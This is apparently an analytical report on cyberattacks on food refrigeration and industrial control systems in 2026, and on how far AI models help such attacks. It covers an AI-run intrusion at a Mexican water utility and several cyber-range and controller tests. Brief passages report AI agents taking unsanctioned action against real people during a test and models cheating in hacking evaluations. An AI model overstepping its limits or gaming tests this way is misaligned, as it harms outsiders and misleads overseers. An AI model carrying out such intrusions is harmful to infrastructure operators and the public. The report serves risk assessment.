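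Later coverage has not settled who carried out the attacks. On 22 November, Euronews' *Hot freezers, lost GPS and fake bombs* (2026) reported that only three of the incidents counted by Europe's main technology industry group had a known culprit. Three days later, the headline of The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026) attributed the European attacks in general to Shahid Kaveh. France's narrower accusation remains the only official one.

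### What the victims had in common

The French victims included competing supermarket groups, a wholesaler, family butchers and a slaughterhouse. No single owner, warehouse or computer network linked them all, and a competition authority would judge the market fairly healthy from this list.

Many of the attacked sites used refrigeration equipment from the same manufacturer, the Danish company Danfoss. The company told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that all 17 affected Dutch sites used its systems, and ABC News reports that the French attack also involved them. In Ireland, SuperValu's owner said the attack affected one model of refrigeration, but the statement quoted by ABC News does not name the maker. Danfoss equipment may not have been involved in every attack, since the two pro-Russian groups also named a second brand, though their claims are not very reliable.

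Which shops were hit depended on how each had connected its equipment as well as on the make. ICA said that its affected shops operated outside the chain's central network, so the exposed shops seem to have been those that had made their own arrangements. The usual worry about centralisation is the opposite, that one intrusion into a company-wide network will stop every site. Independence from head office did not protect these shops, because other independent shops had made similar arrangements with similar equipment.

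Age was a further factor. The maker of many of the French units said that several were obsolete or running outdated software.

### Why market shares miss this

If a town has five supermarkets, each owned by a different chain and each with a fifth of food sales, its Herfindahl-Hirschman index for food retailing is 5 × 20² = 2,000. If four of them use refrigeration controllers from one manufacturer and the fifth uses another brand, the index for controllers, weighted by food sales, is 80² + 20² = 6,800. Food retailing in this town is concentrated, and the supply of refrigeration controllers is far more concentrated.

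The difference matters because shops that share equipment do not fail independently. Suppose that each of four shops has a 1 in 100 chance of losing its refrigeration in a given month. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all four lose it that month is 1 in 100 million. If a single fault in shared equipment would stop all four, and that fault has a 1 in 100 chance of happening that month, the chance is at least 1 in 100. Customers who count on going to a rival shop are assuming that the causes are unrelated.

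Even an index of equipment makers would be incomplete. If only two of the four shops have connected their controllers in a way that exposes them, an intruder can affect 40% of the town's food sales rather than 80%. An accurate measure would have to combine the equipment's make, its condition and how the owner set it up. No such figures appear to be public for food refrigeration in any country, so it is impossible to say whether the 700 French sites were most of those at risk or a small fraction.

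The British carbon dioxide shortage of 2021 exposed a similar blind spot in the market shares for meat.

### Is shared equipment a chokepoint?

A maker of refrigeration controls looks less like a chokepoint than a port or a slaughterhouse does, because it never handles food. If its factory burned down, the controllers already in shops would keep working, and most shoppers would never hear about the fire. Its market share is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the company stopped operating.

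The argument for treating the equipment as a chokepoint is based on the units already installed. A great deal of food may depend on one product to stay cold, and if every unit fails at once, there may be no quick replacement. Engineers cannot visit hundreds of shops on the same morning, and parts may be scarce when every owner orders them together. Rival shops would normally cover for each other, but they may be waiting for the same engineers. Repairs also depend on many separate owners. Some are small businesses with nobody responsible for computer security, and no head office can order all the owners to update their equipment.

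The 2026 attacks support only part of this argument. They showed that one kind of equipment can fail at hundreds of unrelated businesses overnight, and that the failure can destroy food rather than just delay it. But they did not show that the food was hard to replace. In the second wave, Coop lost refrigeration at fewer than 1% of its Swedish shops, and its other shops had ample capacity to serve customers.

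The equipment is better described as a shared dependency, which becomes a chokepoint only if the sites that fail together handle more food than the remaining sites can replace in time. The October attack came much closer to that than the November one, but still not very close. Nobody seems to know how much food depends on each make of controller, so it would be sensible to find out, as food companies and governments already do for large processors and ports.

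### Was AI involved?

No public evidence shows that AI played a part in either wave. Sabin wrote on 6 November that nothing yet clearly linked the refrigeration attacks to AI or automation. CERT-FR's report of 9 November does not mention AI. On 13 November, DomainTools Investigations concluded that the method was "trivial" and within the reach of any individual or group. No evidence of AI use appears to have been published since then.

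The attackers may have used AI despite the lack of evidence. Investigators cannot tell from a tampered refrigerator whether the person responsible asked a chatbot for advice. Proof would more likely come from the attackers' computers or an AI company's records, and investigators have published neither.

Ordinary software could account for the scale of the French attack. Nobody could attend to 700 sites by hand in one night, but a program can repeat a task hundreds of times without AI. According to CERT-FR, Shahid Kaveh has had software of that kind for other industrial equipment since at least June 2024.

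If the attack was as easy as the experts say, AI would have added little to its chance of success. Any help would have been in speed or scale, for example by shortening the preparation. If a later AI-assisted intrusion spoiled food at several hundred shops, the damage alone would not show what AI had contributed, because the attackers in the French case may have done the same without it.

Mike Searight, a former government technology official, compared the refrigeration attacks with the summer's attacks on American water systems, telling Sabin that "nobody looked until it made the news". AI tools still need a weakness to exploit, and in the refrigeration attacks, owners had left one in place at hundreds of sites. The day after the second wave, the NCSC warned that AI could speed up existing methods of attack and that organisations running outdated technology would be especially vulnerable.

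## How has AI been used in attacks on industrial control systems?

Attackers have used AI to look for industrial control systems, to write software for attacking them and, in at least one case, to try to break into them. No public evidence shows that AI has helped anyone take over a plant's machinery or cause physical damage. In the best-documented case, at a Mexican water utility, the attacker never got into the control systems. The attackers who got furthest, at American water utilities, may not have used AI.

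### Grading the cases

The best evidence of AI's role comes from the attackers' files or from logs kept by the company whose model they used. An agency's judgement is weaker evidence because, even if the agency has seen such records, outsiders can't check them. Inference is weaker still, for example assuming that an attack used AI because it resembled one that did.

The cases also differ in how far the attackers got. Some only searched for equipment or prepared to attack it. The next stage is entry, which means getting into a victim's network, though this may be only the office network. After that comes control, which means being able to command the industrial equipment, and then a physical effect, which is a change in what that equipment does.

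| Case | Evidence of AI's role | How far the attackers got |
|---|---|---|
| Water utility in Monterrey, January 2026 | Attacker's files | Entry to the office network; attempt on the control systems failed |
| US industrial controllers, advisory of August 2026 | Agencies' judgement | Search and preparation, with access to some controllers |
| US water utilities, summer 2026 | Inference | Physical effects in some towns |

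### The intrusion in Monterrey

In January 2026 an unknown attacker got into the office network of Monterrey's water and drainage utility, in northern Mexico. The same attacker stole data from several Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of material from the campaign in late February and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, to help analyse the part about the utility.

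Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of these files, most of them programs that AI had written. The attacker used commercial models from two companies. Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, including planning the intrusion and writing and correcting the software. OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish.

The attacker had not previously shown interest in industrial equipment. While surveying the office network, Claude found a system connected to the utility's operational technology (OT), identified it and marked it as a valuable target. Claude's automated attempt to get in failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had breached the control systems.

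The files are strong evidence of how the attacker and Claude divided the work, because they include the software itself and the changes Claude made when something failed. They are much weaker evidence of how much AI increased the attacker's capabilities. Dragos estimates that AI reduced days or weeks of programming to hours, but it had no comparable attacker working without AI to measure against. Its account of Claude's work at the utility begins after the attacker was inside, so AI may or may not have helped the attacker get in.

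Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and recommends more of it, so it has a commercial reason to make the threat sound serious. But it also concludes that current AI models give attackers no new capabilities against industrial equipment, and that some public discussion has exaggerated what autonomous AI can do to infrastructure. Those conclusions are more believable because they do little to help its sales.

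The change of target may be the most important finding for other industries. In Monterrey, AI drew a data thief's attention to a control system that they might otherwise have overlooked. The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but thinks it is unlikely to change their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

Something similar could happen at a food company, because few ransomware gangs are likely to be experts in refrigeration or packing machinery. If AI tools routinely recognise OT, more intrusions into office networks could lead to attempts to attack the machinery. But one case can't show how often that would happen, and many gangs would have little reason to try when locking the office computers is often enough to stop a plant.

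### The US advisory of August 2026

On 19 August 2026, several US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, warned of "an active threat" from unidentified attackers who were using AI-written software against industrial controllers made by the German company Siemens (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). They said AI was "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to write such working tools. AI was also helping the attackers adapt when defenders responded, and some of their software was disguised as ordinary monitoring software.

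The attackers were mostly searching and preparing. The agencies thought the attackers were probably studying particular sectors and sites so they could disrupt them later. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reports that they had read information from some controllers. A summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, a university research centre, is titled *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* but describes reconnaissance and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

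Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests OT security, told Greig that this was the first half of an operation and that the second half would take little effort. He may be right about simple equipment. Attackers who targeted European refrigerators in the autumn did great damage just by raising temperatures. A more complicated industrial process could be harder to disrupt without staff noticing and correcting it, but the August advisory provides no evidence on whether it is.

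Press accounts of the advisory do not explain how the agencies knew that AI had written the software. They may have recovered the attackers' files, as Gambit did, or recognised patterns typical of AI-written code, which would be less reliable. Several agencies would probably not have endorsed the claim without some direct evidence, but outsiders cannot verify the claim.

Reports differ on how directly the advisory concerned food. Infosecurity Magazine lists food and agriculture among several sectors at significant risk because they use these controllers. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, lists it among the sectors that the attackers were targeting most heavily, along with manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals and commercial facilities. A list that broad may reflect where the controllers are installed more than which sectors the attackers sought out. Neither report names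 a food company that the attackers had reached.

### Did the attackers of US water utilities use AI?

In late July, attackers interfered with equipment at American water utilities. The attack affected more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota (CBS News, *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*), and state officials said it had targeted the systems' operational technology (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). By early August, dozens of utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions.

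The attackers changed the water pressure in some towns. Some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation, according to *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026). Investigators suspected Iran. The disruption was limited, but it was physical, so these attackers got further than the one in Monterrey.

The argument that AI was involved in the water intrusions is inferred from the equipment. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the August advisory concerned a type of device that had played a key role in those intrusions. That is a reason to look for a connection, but it doesn't establish one. Siemens controllers are common, and two groups could attack the same type of equipment with different software. The advisory also named no culprits, so it did not link the AI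 users it described to the break-ins at the utilities.

The suspected attackers had been targeting controllers for some time. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI and other agencies, first appeared on 7 April, more than four months before the warning about AI-written software. By July, federal agencies were warning that the Iranian campaign covered controllers from several manufacturers. French investigators have traced software for attacking industrial equipment to one Iranian unit as far back as June 2024. An experienced group might use AI to save time, but it would not need AI for basic knowledge of controllers.

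We therefore do not know whether AI played any part in the water intrusions. Sabin's article also covers a British power plant that reportedly shut for four days after Iranian-backed hackers broke in. The published details of that attack show no sign of AI either. These attacks are evidence that control systems are vulnerable, but they should not count as examples of what AI can do.

### Official warnings in the autumn of 2026

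The official assessments published in the autumn cover far more attacks than these three cases, but they contain little about OT.

The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to the end of August 2026, according to its annual review, published on 3 November. The agency gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Most successful attacks used familiar methods, and 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four well-known ways.

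The agency also forecast that it was "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. In British intelligence assessments, that phrase normally means a probability of about 80–90%. The UK counts food as a critical infrastructure sector, so such an attack on the office network of a large food company could fulfil the forecast without affecting any machinery. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, the agency's head, warns executives that they may have to explain themselves "when food isn't on shelves".

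At that point, experts had seen companies finding and fixing far more software flaws, but had not seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting those flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It blamed the wide availability of AI hacking software, written for legitimate security testing, and of cheap models to run it, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

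These statements can both be true. The annual review's figures end in August, just before the rise began. AI-assisted attacks can also increase without an equal increase in total attacks, if existing attackers start using AI for work they used to do by hand. The NCSC gave no count, so it is impossible to tell how many of these attacks would have happened without AI.

On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-assisted campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. It did not name any victims or give a number. Earlier that week CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" such incidents, some at critical infrastructure organisations. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) points out that these may include failed attempts. People still chose the targets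 and supervised the software.

In October a Chinese group used AI to target more than 200 organisations in 14 countries in 11 days, according to research by the security company CrowdStrike that Sabin cites. The group planted malicious software at nine of them, The Hacker News reports. That is a success rate of less than 5%, but a group that attacked only 20 organisations in the same time would have to succeed at almost half of them to reach nine. Microsoft found that in several attacks another group, aligned with the Chinese state, gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it.

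These attacks were on ordinary computer networks and online services. The software that the FBI described automates work up to the theft of data, and the NCSC's November warning did not cover OT. The attacks are good evidence that AI is making attackers faster and letting them attack more organisations at once, but they support a forecast about control systems only indirectly. They are relevant because an attacker often has to get through the office network before reaching the control systems. The faster an attacker does that, the less time the owner has to react before an attempt on the machinery.

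### Does AI matter if the equipment is already exposed?

Security agencies and companies mostly agree that AI has not given attackers new methods. They disagree about how much that should reassure anyone.

The US agencies emphasise that AI reduces the skill and time needed for an attack. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an industrial security company, told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or study its technical manuals before they could attack it successfully. AI can now do much of that reading. The Monterrey attacker, for example, showed no real knowledge of industrial systems.

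Some argue that much of the equipment was never difficult to attack. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, accepts that AI makes it easier to attack industrial systems, but told Infosecurity Magazine that the real lesson was to "stop giving attackers a path to the critical system". Many owners do not know that their controllers are exposed, because an outside contractor set up the connection. The NCSC also says that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. The refrigeration attacks, which experts called trivial, fit this view.

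Both sides can be right, because AI can increase the number of victims even if it only works on equipment that was already easy to attack. Suppose 200 plants have exposed control systems, and their owners fix ten of them a month. A group that can attack ten a month without AI will have reached 100 plants by the time the owners have fixed the other 100. If AI lets the group attack 100 a month, it will reach about 180 plants in under two months, leaving none exposed. To keep the number of victims at 100, the owners would have to fix them ten times as fast.

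This assumes that the group wants to attack every plant it can. A government holding back for political reasons would not attack more plants just because it could. It also assumes that AI is no better than a person at getting into a well-protected plant. If AI could get into those plants, fixing the exposed equipment would no longer be enough. None of the three cases shows AI getting past good protections on a control system. Controlled tests are a better way to find out whether it can, since they can compare the same task with and without AI.

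Attackers also differ in how much they gain from AI. The NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical British infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed that states were linked to about 75% of them, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Governments can usually hire the experts they need, so AI mainly saves them time. It would make more difference to a criminal or political group that has never had anyone who understands control systems. Such groups are probably less patient than a government and may have less reason to hold back.

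AI hacking software tries so many things that it is easy to detect, according to the NCSC, though the agency warns that later versions may be stealthier. This gives defenders an advantage for now, but only if someone is monitoring the network.

### Has AI helped anyone attack a food company's machinery?

No public case appears to involve an AI-assisted attack on a named food company's operational technology. The August advisory comes closest, because the agencies described AI-written software for attacking controllers and listed food and agriculture among the sectors concerned. But they did not identify any food company that had lost control of its equipment. The refrigeration attacks affected hundreds of food businesses' control systems without any known use of AI. The Monterrey attacker did use AI, but in an intrusion at a water utility.

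Food is also missing from the FBI's published list of sectors targeted with one widely used AI hacking tool. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) quotes the list, which includes finance, healthcare, energy and manufacturing. Some of the victims could still be food companies, since food factories are manufacturers.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened. Details of the Monterrey intrusion became public because Gambit happened to recover the attacker's files, and most victims never see such files.

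## What can AI systems do in industrial-control tests?

AI models can attack small, poorly protected computer networks without human help, and one completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts. Other models have failed the same test, and the strongest models of autumn 2026 have no published result on it. Researchers can record everything a model does in a test, which investigators of real attacks can rarely do. But the results apply to a factory only if the test resembles one.

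### Questions, simulations and comparisons

In the cheapest test, a model answers hundreds of questions, for example about how controllers and safety systems work, and a computer marks the answers. A model that gets most of them wrong is unlikely to be much help to an attacker. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could help, because someone can pass a written exam on refrigeration and still not know what to do when a compressor malfunctions. The model may also have seen some of the answers in training.

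A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model works alone towards a set goal, such as stealing a file or disrupting a machine. It tests whether the model can carry out a long series of steps and recover from mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used to rely on puzzles with a single hidden answer. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems, and poorly represented the monitoring that real defenders use.

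Neither kind of test measures uplift. An uplift study randomly splits volunteers into two groups, gives AI to only one, and compares how many in each complete the same simulated attack. A model that fails a range might still produce a large uplift because a person could help it past the step where it got stuck, while an expert who could have carried out the attack anyway might gain nothing from a model that succeeds.

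Uplift studies are expensive because they need volunteers, time and realistic equipment. Anthropic calls its uplift trials "high-effort" and may skip them for models that are no more capable than earlier ones.

### The British simulations

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, contains AISI's newest published range results. AISI tested early versions of the model on two simulated office networks and one industrial control system, allowing 100 million tokens (roughly 75 million English words) per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

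The table adds the results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. Scores out of ten give the number of complete attacks in ten attempts. The other figures show how far a model got on its best attempt.

| Simulated network | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones": office network | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Similar to Opus 5 | 8 of 10 |
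| "Doing Life": office network with basic defences | – | Failed (21 of 23 steps) | Failed (21 of 23 steps) | Failed (22 of 23 steps) |
| "Cooling Tower": industrial control system | Failed | 3 of 10 | Failed | Failed (3 of 5 checkpoints) |

With only ten attempts, these rates are rough. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and the gap between six and eight successes could easily be due to chance.

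Progress on Cooling Tower was quick at first. No model had completed the simulation when AISI tested GPT-5.5 in the spring, but a newer version of Mythos Preview did so within weeks. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of eight months the previous November. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both then exceeded that trend.

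In their early failures on Cooling Tower, GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both got stuck in the office computers between them and the control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A low score on this range may therefore reflect a model's skill with office networks more than its understanding of machinery.

General hacking ability doesn't fully predict performance on industrial-control tests either. In an Anthropic test of whether models could turn known browser flaws into working attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88% of trials and Opus 5 in 52%. But Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 on Cooling Tower, so using the browser test to guess which model was more dangerous to a factory would have given the wrong answer.

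AISI concluded that Opus 5 could attack small office networks with weak security once it was inside them. AISI drew "no strong conclusion" about whether the model could attack operational technology (OT) on its own.

### Stronger models, but no industrial results

The developers' later system cards do not fill this gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, appeared on 1 September. It describes the model's hacking ability as the strongest of any model Anthropic had released, but the four tests of that ability it reports were all on ordinary software.

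Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. OpenAI believes Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one test, it broke into a web browser after 29 hours, then needed another 12 to adapt the attack to the version the public uses.

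OpenAI lists the disruption of industrial control systems among the catastrophic risks from Astra, but its published cybersecurity results do not include a test on such a system.

In outside testing, the security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones. But Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top "Elite" category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

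Astra and Mythos 5.1 would probably do better on Cooling Tower than the models in the table, because some earlier models got stuck on ordinary office computers. This is a guess, and the reversal between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is a reason to be cautious. AISI does not appear to have published a newer range result by late October.

Freely downloadable models are also catching up. AISI found in July that recent ones performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the shorter gap also applies to industrial systems, a downloadable model could match Mythos Preview's May result between September and December 2026. This matters because a developer cannot monitor or cut off someone who runs a model on their own computers.

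### The controller test of September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Vedere Labs, the research arm of the security company Forescout, published a test on a real programmable logic controller (PLC). Its researchers had previously developed a working attack on one PLC, and they tested whether Claude could adapt it to a similar PLC from the same manufacturer.

*$536 and 8 Hours* (Paganini, 2026) describes a test in which Claude developed a working attack on an industrial controller, with a lot of help from researchers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 crashed the controller but failed to take it over. The researchers then switched to the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 and steered it away from false leads and dead ends. Developing the attack took eight hours in total and cost $536. When Claude tried to improve the attack, it permanently disabled the controller.

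Daniel dos Santos, who leads research at Vedere Labs, told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude could not build the attack entirely on its own and needed a researcher to focus it on what to exploit and how. The researchers concluded that AI could make such attacks easier, but that there were still significant hurdles to repeating this one without human guidance.

Most criminals could afford $536, but fewer could supply the human part of the work, because the helpers were specialists who had already built the original attack. The test also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how long the same researchers would have needed without Claude and can't measure uplift.

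By the time the report came out, Anthropic had released three versions of Opus newer than the models tested, and the last of them was a large improvement. In the browser test, Opus 5 produced a working attack in 52% of trials, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. A current model might need much less guidance in the PLC test.

Experts at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, also used Claude in a test, imitating attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant so that defenders could find weaknesses before attackers did. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* says this took far less time than it would have without Claude. The saving appears to be an estimate, since measuring it would require a second team to do the same work unaided. The test is good evidence that AI can speed up experts, but an attacker with no industrial experience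 might gain more or less than they did.

### Higher scores from two companies

The consultancy Booz Allen reported much better results for AI than AISI did. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that models in the company's isolated laboratory met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one case, they started from a foothold at the edge of the network and reached the industrial part in just over 16 minutes.

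Booz Allen's test came almost three months after AISI's results for Opus 5, so newer models may explain some of the difference. Its scenarios may also have been easier, but this is hard to tell from a perfect score, which doesn't show where the models would begin to fail. AISI's ranges are more informative about those limits, and AISI, unlike Booz Allen, has no security services to sell. However, Booz Allen used real machinery, so its result is harder to dismiss as an artefact of simulation.

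Frenos, another security company, tested planning by giving ten models information about possible industrial targets and asking them to work out the steps to a particular goal. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that three of the ten produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered among the most advanced succeeded in only 18–32%. The best downloadable model from outside the United States succeeded 36% of the time, and the best American downloadable model 5%.

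There were 2,520 attempts in all, so chance is unlikely to explain such wide gaps. Some models may have refused to help, which would lower their scores even if they had the ability. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can check.

Frenos' 90% also cannot be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 30% on Cooling Tower, because a plan can look right and still fail when tried on the equipment. However, Frenos used fairly simple software to guide the models, and its co-founder thought a better set-up could have raised their scores.

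### From the laboratory to the plant

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than a real network in several ways. They are small, and AISI builds in common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords. The model starts with a foothold and a goal, so it doesn't have to choose a victim or find a way in. Software records suspicious activity, but nobody responds to it. In a real company, someone might notice the intruder and disconnect the network during the attack.

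Even basic defences seem to hinder AI systems. Doing Life resembles The Last Ones but adds protections such as antivirus software on every machine. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones eight times out of ten but never completed Doing Life, though it came within one step. AISI takes this as further evidence that models can get through a small network with basic protections if nobody is defending it.

Simulations also leave out much of what makes a plant difficult to control. A real plant may have mechanical safety devices that work without a computer, operators who know how the machines usually sound, and valves that stick. Disrupting a simulated machine may be enough to pass a test, but causing lasting damage in a factory could require knowledge of that factory's process. These differences matter less for an attacker who only wants to stop production.

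Other features of the tests make AI look weaker than it is. AISI expects models would do better with more than 100 million tokens, and a determined attacker could pay for more. On shorter tasks, AISI deliberately holds scores down with a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens, because without it the best models succeed too often for AISI to measure the trend.

An attacker can also try again. If attempts are independent, a model with a 30% chance of success per attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. Retrying would help less against a defended plant, where the first failure might alert the staff.

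Test scores sometimes overstate what models can do. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. OpenAI suspects that Astra's perfect score on one test was inflated because the model had learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different one it had learned in training. The score is therefore a poor guide to how well Astra finds new flaws. But recalling old flaws is useful for attacking factories, which often run software that is years out of date.

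Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected commands, so even an unsuccessful attack may disrupt them. The researchers counted Claude's last attempt in the Forescout test as a failure, but a factory would have lost a controller. An error-prone AI system might therefore be more dangerous to machinery than its success rate suggests, particularly if its user doesn't care what it breaks.

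Testing AI on a working plant would answer some of these questions, but few owners would accept the risk. Even laboratory tests may affect people outside the laboratory. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine hacking test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### Has anyone tested a food plant?

No public test appears to have modelled a food plant. The published accounts describe a cooling tower, water treatment and general industrial equipment. Food factories use similar controllers, so some of the skills would transfer, but the tests provide no estimate of how much food an attack would spoil or how long it would stop production.

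An industrial-control test for food would need to measure those losses as well as whether the model reached the controls. On a cyber range that scored only access to the refrigeration, the attack on the French blood service would have counted as a complete success, even though the stock survived.

Harder simulations would also be of limited use for judging the risk to the simplest food equipment, because attacks as easy as those on refrigerators in 2026 do not require a model that can complete Cooling Tower. The tests are more relevant to large processing plants with better-protected networks, where an attacker would have to get through several layers of computers to reach the machinery.

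## When would an attack become a systemic food disruption?

For an attack to cause a systemic disruption, five conditions have to hold:

1. Attackers get into a company's systems.
2. The intrusion causes a physical stoppage, by halting production or deliveries or by spoiling food.
3. Many sites stop together, or one stoppage removes a large share of supply.
4. The stoppage outlasts spare capacity and stocks.
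5. Buyers cannot find a substitute.

Slack includes spare capacity and stocks, which provide more of the same product, and substitutes, which are other brands or other foods.

Most attacks fail at least one of these five conditions. If each had a 50% chance of holding once the previous ones did, one attempted attack in 32 would become systemic. The 50% is invented, and nobody has the data to estimate the real chances. But AI could lead to more systemic disruptions without making any single attack worse. If it doubled the number of break-ins and nothing else changed, the expected number of systemic disruptions would also double. The increase would be smaller if the extra victims were mostly small businesses whose closure few shoppers would notice.

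AI could increase the frequency of break-ins. It could also affect breadth, which is how much supply one attack removes, and duration, which is how long that supply stays lost. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others.

### Getting in and stopping production

Attackers regularly gain access to food companies. Access is the condition for systemic disruption that AI most plausibly affects, as the autumn's warnings from Britain's NCSC and the FBI suggest.

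Few intrusions stop physical operations. When one does, it is usually because the company shut its own plants as a precaution, as JBS did. The evidence that AI helps attackers interfere with machinery is thin and comes mostly from laboratory tests. In one, a model completed a simulated industrial attack in three of ten attempts.

Even attackers who wreck control equipment may fail to stop the process it controls. On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's computer-incident team, CERT Polska, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The attackers damaged control equipment at the points where the wind and solar farms connect to the grid. The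 grid operator lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but they kept generating electricity. At the power plant, security software blocked the attackers' destructive program, and the heating stayed on.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes a simultaneous attack that had a more serious effect at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 people. The attackers shut down machinery there, including a steam turbine. Staff reacted quickly, the outage was short, and customers kept their heating.

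The attackers' identity is disputed. CERT Polska linked the attacks to a group that analysts associate with Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026). Either way, the attackers were capable and set out to cause damage in midwinter, but nobody lost heat or power as a result.

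This offers food companies only limited reassurance, because a wind turbine can keep turning without instructions from a distant control room, but a packing line would probably stop if its own PLC failed. The smaller heating plant is a closer comparison, and the outcome there depended on how fast the staff responded.

### How far one failure spreads

A few attacks have been broad, including those on JBS and on French refrigeration. Breadth matters partly because businesses that would normally cover for each other stop operating at the same time, as happened in the meatpacking closures of 2020.

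How many people run short of food also depends on where the losses occur. Schueller, Diem and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Propagation of disruptions in supply networks of essential goods*, using a model of Austria's pork supply. Working with the agriculture ministry, they mapped 22,938 farms, slaughterhouses, processors, distribution centres and supermarkets, the 44,355 supply links between them, and the 116 districts where people buy the meat.

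The simulation shuts one of these premises completely and follows the loss towards the shops. Each buyer loses output in proportion to what it bought from the failed supplier:

buyer's remaining supply = sum of (each supplier's normal share × that supplier's remaining output)

For example, a processor that buys 30% of its pork from a closed slaughterhouse sells 30% less. A distribution centre that gets half its pork from that processor then loses 15% of its supply. Once the losses reach the shops, the model counts the people in districts that receive less than 66% of their normal pork, which is the model's threshold for a critical shortage.

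| Simulated failure | National pork supply lost | People with a critical shortage |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution centre | 10% | About 20% |
| One large slaughterhouse | 6% | None |

The two failures remove fairly similar amounts of pork, but they spread the loss differently. The slaughterhouse sells to many processors, which supply rival supermarket chains, so every district loses a little. The distribution centre serves one chain's shops in one region, and its failure puts almost 2 million people there below the threshold. Only about 30 premises in the whole network could cause a critical shortage on their own.

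These results describe what would happen if nobody reacted. The model assumes that businesses hold no stock and do not find other suppliers, and that shoppers do not drive to the next district. It also ignores how long a closure lasts, so it treats one day the same as one year. The 66% threshold is a modeling choice rather than a nutritional minimum, and Austrians who cannot find pork can eat other foods. Much of the map is estimated because detailed delivery records came from a single supermarket chain with about a quarter of the market.

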